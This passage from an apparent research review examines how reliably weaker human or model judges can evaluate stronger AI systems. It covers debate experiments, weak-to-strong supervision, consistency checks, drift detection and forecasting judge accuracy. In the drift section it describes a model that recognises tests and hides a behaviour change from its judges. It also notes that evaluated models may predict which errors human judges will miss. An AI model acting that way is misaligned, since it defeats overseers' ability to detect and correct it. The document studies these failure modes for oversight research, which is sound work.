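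The human result is also weaker than it first appears. The reported percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges answering correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards. With that many judges, the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the improvement could have come from people losing confidence in a wrong belief without learning which statement was true. Without an assigned belief, all five models in the table were more accurate after the debate than people were, including the three whose accuracy fell.

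Combining judges helped people more than models. Weighting people's votes by their confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no voting method significantly improved the models' accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time.

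These results show that a curve fitted to model judges can get even the direction of an effect wrong for people, though they don't show that people are better judges than models. This error matters less if the future judge will be a model, as in a chain where each generation judges the next. If the judge will be a person, the experimenter needs human verdicts at several points along the curve, collected on the same outputs that the models judge.

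### What a simulated gap leaves out

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment differs from the superhuman case, both of which could make results look too good. One is *imitation saliency*. Models learn from human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. A large model has had much less training in predicting a small model's mistakes. The equivalent danger in a judge experiment is that the evaluated model can predict which errors a person will overlook. Current models may not be able to predict this for a weak model judge, which would make that judge harder to fool.

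The other is *pretraining leakage*. Today's tasks, or similar ones, appear in the text that models learn from, often with a person's explanation. A superhuman system could rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. That knowledge would be harder to elicit, and a judge would have less to check the system's answers against. Burns and colleagues began to address this problem by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. The stronger model was still much more accurate than its supervisor.

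Burns and colleagues also proposed checks for later researchers, and some experiments since then resemble them. They wanted tasks more complicated than classification, and judges in the debate studies now assess whole programs and mathematical solutions. They also wanted to know whether weakly supervised systems stay reliable when another model trains against them, and the mathematics experiment tested this directly with a weak judge. They suggested having schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, to see whether people and small models give similar results. Carro and colleagues' non-experts are a near equivalent of the schoolchildren, and their results differed from those of small models. None of these experiments removes the leakage, because all of them use questions that people have already answered.

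A person judging a superhuman system may have one advantage over the judges in these experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that its judge and solver have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman system. A person may therefore notice errors that similarly trained models share. Nobody has measured whether this advantage outweighs the disadvantages above.

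Experiments also give the judge a manageable number of outputs. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. They also found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects commented less per line as the amount of code grew. A degradation curve describes accuracy only on outputs the judge reads, so it would not show this decline.

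### Where AI already exceeds its human judges

The best chess and Go programs have outplayed every person for years. People didn't have to judge the programs' moves to develop them, because the rules determine who has won. Their success shows that a system can become superhuman when its results are easy to score, but it is little evidence of how well people can evaluate a superhuman answer when no score is available.

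These games could still add points to the curve. A very strong engine can label the advice of a weaker one that also outplays every person, so even a grandmaster would be a weak judge with a known capability gap. The experiment would have real people judging a superhuman model, but it would not involve persuasion unless the experimenter also had a language model argue for the moves.

#### Consistency checks

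People can sometimes prove that a superhuman system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for sets of answers that could not all be right. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI model making bail decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to their record.

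Each contradiction between two answers means that at least one of them is wrong. If a share $v$ of such pairs contradict each other, then

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{v}{2}.$$

When the answers in 10% of pairs contradict each other, at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because a system that makes the same mistake both times passes the check.

An experimenter could use the same logic to test a judge by showing it the two contradictory answers separately, without saying that they are related. If the judge accepts both, it has made at least one error, which the experimenter can count without an answer key. This would work at any level of capability. However, the test would miss consistent mistakes, which a more capable system may well make more often, so the count is a minimum and could fall even as the judge gets worse.

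#### Research mathematics

AI systems now solve some research mathematics problems, such as the Erdős problem that Aristotle resolved with a Lean proof. People who could not have found such a proof can still confirm the result, because Lean checks the steps and they mainly need to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

However, an experimenter can't determine a judge's true-negative rate from one correct proof without also knowing how many faulty AI proofs of similar difficulty mathematicians would have accepted. The prospects look worse without a proof checker, because the model judges that Chen and colleagues tested on research mathematics did no better than chance.

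### Judging only whether something has changed

A developer may only need to know whether an update has changed a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* argues that a weaker judge is good enough for this if it can recognise a good answer and has the same blind spots for the old and new versions of the model.

Two small models answered questions about topics such as acquiring resources and accepting human control, before and after training on harmful advice. The judge correctly found no difference between two samples from the same model. With a few hundred replies from each version, it could detect changes of 3 to 11 percentage points.

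According to the paper, a judge cannot detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots or that none of the questions touches. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it can also defeat the comparison, however capable the judge. The questions averaged 6 out of 7 on a rating of how much they looked like tests. Those that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others, which is mildly reassuring about accidental changes but not about a model that deliberately hides a change.

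One result shows how a model can change without any judge detecting it. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, Qwen3.5-9B was tested with reasoning on, and it answered almost exactly like a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the two versions differed by 30 points. A better judge would not have found this difference in the test with reasoning on, because the answers that showed it were not included.

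The argument for a weaker judge is still largely untested. Two samples from one model contain the same kinds of mistakes, so comparing them can't show whether the judge's blind spots stay the same when the model changes. The evaluated models had only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and one of the judges was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is presumably much more capable than either model. A proper test would repeat the experiment with a judge that is clearly weaker than the models and compare its findings with labelled answers. Until somebody does that, a developer could use a weak judge to flag changes worth investigating. A shift in its verdicts is much more informative than no shift, because it means that either the model's behaviour has changed or its mistakes have become easier or harder to see.

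### Testing a forecast

The most direct test of transfer is to fit the degradation curve to older models with smaller gaps, use it to predict a judge's accuracy on newer models with larger gaps, and compare the prediction with the measured accuracy. Experimenters could do much of this retrospectively, because many older judges and evaluated models are still available to download.

The experimenter has to fix the curve, the tasks and the measure of the gap before looking at any verdicts on the newer models. Otherwise they could pick whichever curve happens to fit. The forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as the assumption that accuracy stays where it was at the widest earlier gap. All the models should attempt the same tasks, which have to be hard enough that the newest models fail a useful number of them.

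Using only a few models would make the test too easy to pass. Suppose the curve is a straight line and the judge's true-negative rate on each model typically differs from that line by 8 points, as in the previous section's example. The table shows how precisely the line would predict the rate for one new model at a gap of 4.

| Earlier models | Their gaps | 95% margin for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
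| 5 | 0 to 2 | ±56 points |
| 15 | 0 to 2 | ±28 points |
| 15 | 0 to 3 | ±22 points |

With five earlier models, almost any result would count as a success. Even with 15, the test would detect only a large error, so the experimenter should repeat the forecast with several judges and several newer models.

No published study appears to have run this test on a judge-degradation curve. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed a similar question as open, asking whether scaling laws can predict errors across many orders of magnitude. Singh and colleagues had only two groups of models, so they had no third group to check a trend. The nearest thing to a result is in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, where judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A curve fitted just before a change in how developers train models could fail in the same way.

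A successful forecast would show that the trend held over a jump of known size on particular tasks, but not that it continues once the evaluated model is better than every person. The same test in chess could show that. A version with human judges would need one group of people to assess older and newer models in the same period. Comparing new verdicts with ones collected years ago would confuse the effect of better models with the effect of what people have since learned about how language models go wrong.
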